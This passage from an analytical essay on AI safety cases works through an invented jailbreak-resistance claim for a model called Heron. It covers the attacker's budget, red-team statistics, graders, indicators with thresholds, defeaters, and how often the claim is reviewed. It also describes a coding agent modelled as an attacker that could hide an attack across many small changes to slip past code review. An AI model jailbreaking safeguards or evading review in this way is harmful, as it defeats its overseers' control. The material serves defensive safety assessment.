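| Access | Up to five paid accounts, with bans in force; the attacker sees only replies and refusals | Whether a banned user can open a sixth account |
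| Budget | 40 hours, $500 and 20,000 queries | Whether any known attack fits within all three limits |
| Success | One technique that gets answers to 45 of 60 secret questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives | Whether the questions cover the help an attacker would need |
| Tests | 100 professional red-teamers worked separately in November 2026, and none succeeded | The logs, for signs that testers shared ideas |
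| Grader | An AI grader, with biologists checking any technique that scores above 20; together they caught 90 of 100 known jailbreaks | The same 100 jailbreaks, with other graders |
| Margin | Twice the attacker's hours, money and queries, plus professional skill | Pay records and query counts |
| Exclusions | Teams, insiders, stolen weights, larger automated attacks and buyers of private jailbreaks | Whether another claim covers each of these |
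| Review date | 1 March 2027 | The growth rate behind the date |
| Events that void the claim sooner | A public universal jailbreak; a published automated attack that fits the budget; an open-weight model as capable as the red team's best assistant; any change to the model, its safeguards or who can use it | Whether any of these has happened |

A reviewer of the vague version can confirm that experts tested the model and that the company knows of no universal jailbreak. The vague version makes few other claims that could turn out to be false.

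The full version lets the reviewer redo the arithmetic. No successes in 100 attempts, with a grading process that catches 90% of successes, gives an upper bound of 3/(100 × 0.9), or 3.3%. If the process caught only 80%, the bound would be 3.75%, which is still below 5%. But if the testers shared ideas and tried only 50 separate approaches, the bound would be 6.7% even at 90%, and the evidence would no longer support the claim.

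The claim also depends on how success is defined. If Heron's owner required answers to all 60 questions, as Cunningham and colleagues did with their eight questions, fewer techniques would count as universal and the same safeguards would look stronger.

The full claim also makes it easier to see how little protection a 5% limit gives. If 50 such attackers each had a 5% chance of success, there would be a 92% chance that at least one succeeded, and that person could publish the technique. So the company still needs an estimate of the resulting harm and a correction window short enough to limit it.

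The margin sets the review date. At METR's rate of improvement, a twofold margin in working hours would last 3.6 months, so the company reviews the claim after three. The claim also lists events that would void it, because attackers don't improve on a schedule. UK AISI similarly treats outside developments, such as new ways to get around safeguards, as a reason to test a model again.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) drafts a three-month safety claim for an invented robot maker that uses an AI agent to write some of its product code. The claim treats the agent as the attacker. It assumes that the agent codes at least as well as the company's best reviewer, can read the whole review process and can spread an attack over many small changes, but can't alter the systems that check its work. If the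 company changes the agent's model, the software around it or its permissions, the agent may only propose code until it passes new tests. The paper lists code in robots that customers already own as a remaining risk, because suspending the agent would not affect that code.

### Keeping the claim current

Somebody has to watch for the voiding events between review dates. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on the decision to release a model. In older safety-critical industries, engineers maintain a safety case from early design until they retire the system, and a case that only rubber-stamps a decision is called "paper safety". AI safety cases need continued maintenance even more than those in some of these industries. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that aircraft software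 stays frozen after certification, while AI systems keep changing through retraining and new tools.

A dynamic safety case is one that its owners update as evidence comes in from the running system. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires a version of this. Engineers attach indicators to particular claims, and each indicator has a measurement and a threshold. When a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim counts as false and someone has to respond. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, set out the method's rationale and weak points.

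For Heron, some of the indicators might be (all invented):

| Assumption | Measurement | Threshold | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers can't get a finished jailbreak | Working universal jailbreaks found in a weekly search of forums and black markets | One | The head of safeguards blocks it or switches off biology answers within 24 hours |
| The grading process catches 90% of successes | Share of planted successes it catches each month | Below 80% | The head of testing has people regrade the results |
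| Attackers' tools are weaker than the red team's | Best open-weight model's score on a fixed test | Equal to the red team's assistant | The head of safety orders a retest within 30 days |
| Bans limit an attacker to five accounts | Accounts that investigators trace to one banned user | More than five | The head of security tightens identity checks and suspends the claim |

UL 4600 requires some indicators that give early warning, as the open-weight model's score does here, in addition to any that record past failures. An indicator can still stay below its threshold while the assumption behind it is false, for example if investigators fail to trace the sixth account. Ratiu and colleagues therefore propose monitoring the indicators themselves. If none of the early indicators moved before an accident, the company was measuring the wrong things.

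Doubts that are hard to turn into a measurement go on a written list. Safety engineers call a recorded reason for doubt a defeater. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) treat a claim with a defeater, and everything that rests on that claim, as unsupported until someone answers the defeater or accepts it as a small remaining risk.

Barrett and colleagues applied this to part of a template by Goemans and colleagues, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). In that part, the developer promises to take a model offline within seven days of a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack, with one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. One defeater is that new kinds of attack have gone unnoticed for weeks. Another is that executives under commercial pressure may not follow the shutdown plan. For the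 second problem, Barrett and colleagues suggest giving an independent authority oversight of the shutdown decision. Naming the person who must act, as in the Heron table, doesn't help much if that person's employer can overrule them.

They also calculated how much confidence the seven-day promise deserved, given that all seven of its components have to hold. With illustrative confidence levels of 60% to 90% for each component, confidence in the whole promise came to 17%. Reaching 95% overall would take about 99.3% for each, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. This calculation treats the components as independent and penalises a safety case for spelling out more steps, so it is more useful for finding the weakest component than for deciding whether to release a model.

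Sometimes a defeater should remove an assumption. The robot maker's safety case had inherited from DeepMind's the assumption that oversight designed for human employees would also work on AI agents. Barrett and colleagues withdrew it because no measurement could count against it, and replaced it with a detection rate that a red team can measure.

### Objections to dated claims

A claim of "5% until 1 March" looks more exact than it is. The robot maker's main claim has a similar problem, because nobody has derived its target of 1 in 10,000, according to its own list of defeaters. Heron's 5% has a better basis because it comes from a count that others can check and repeat, but its review date has no such basis. If attackers improved twice as fast as METR's rate, the margin would be gone before the end of January. The company can publish the dates that several growth rates would give, but it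 would still be guessing which rate applies to attackers, so the date remains open to a strong charge of false precision.

Publishing the assumptions could also help attackers, who would learn that Heron's claim covers only 20,000 queries. Security specialists usually assume that attackers already know how a system works, and *The Attacker Moves Second* does too. But that knowledge can still help them, as it did against MELON.

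One answer is controlled disclosure, which *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends for sensitive evidence. The developer tells the public that the evidence exists and what role it plays, and shows the evidence itself to trusted outside reviewers. Heron's owner could publish the attacker, the margin and the dates but keep the test questions, query limit and alarm thresholds private. This deals with most of the problem, but the public then has to trust the reviewers.

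Retesting costs money, but time may be the bigger difficulty. Heron's red team worked for 8,000 hours. At $100 an hour (an invented wage), each round would cost $800,000, and four rounds a year would cost $3.2 million. A large developer can afford that, but a small one may not. The outside review of DeepMind's case, which was a single round of comments, took six people about a day a week for three months. A review at that pace would finish just as Heron's claim expired. New models can also arrive in less than three months. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 twelve weeks after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 ten weeks after that.

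Developers can save some of this effort by running automated attacks every week and calling in people when an indicator crosses its threshold. UK AISI has released a tool that stops an evaluation once its estimates are precise enough. Reviewers can concentrate on the parts of the case that have changed. But if a new model changes most of the case, the review takes nearly as long as before, so the objection about time remains strong.

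The objection that has been answered least well is that developers choose their own attackers. Barrett and colleagues warn that people who write a safety case for their own system tend to reason towards the conclusion they want. They compare the developer to a defence lawyer and recommend appointing opponents inside and outside the company to look for flaws. Feakins and colleagues discuss a related criticism by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that writing safety cases harms researchers' thinking and that they should collect evidence instead.

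Naming the attacker at least lets critics see when a weak one was chosen. Heron's owner could fill in every row of its table honestly and still list all the most dangerous attackers under exclusions. A reviewer would notice, but couldn't make the company test against them. A regulator could require those tests by setting a minimum attacker for each kind of harm. Large customers could also refuse to buy without stronger tests. Barrett and colleagues want developers to publish capability results, which would help customers decide how strong an attacker to assume.
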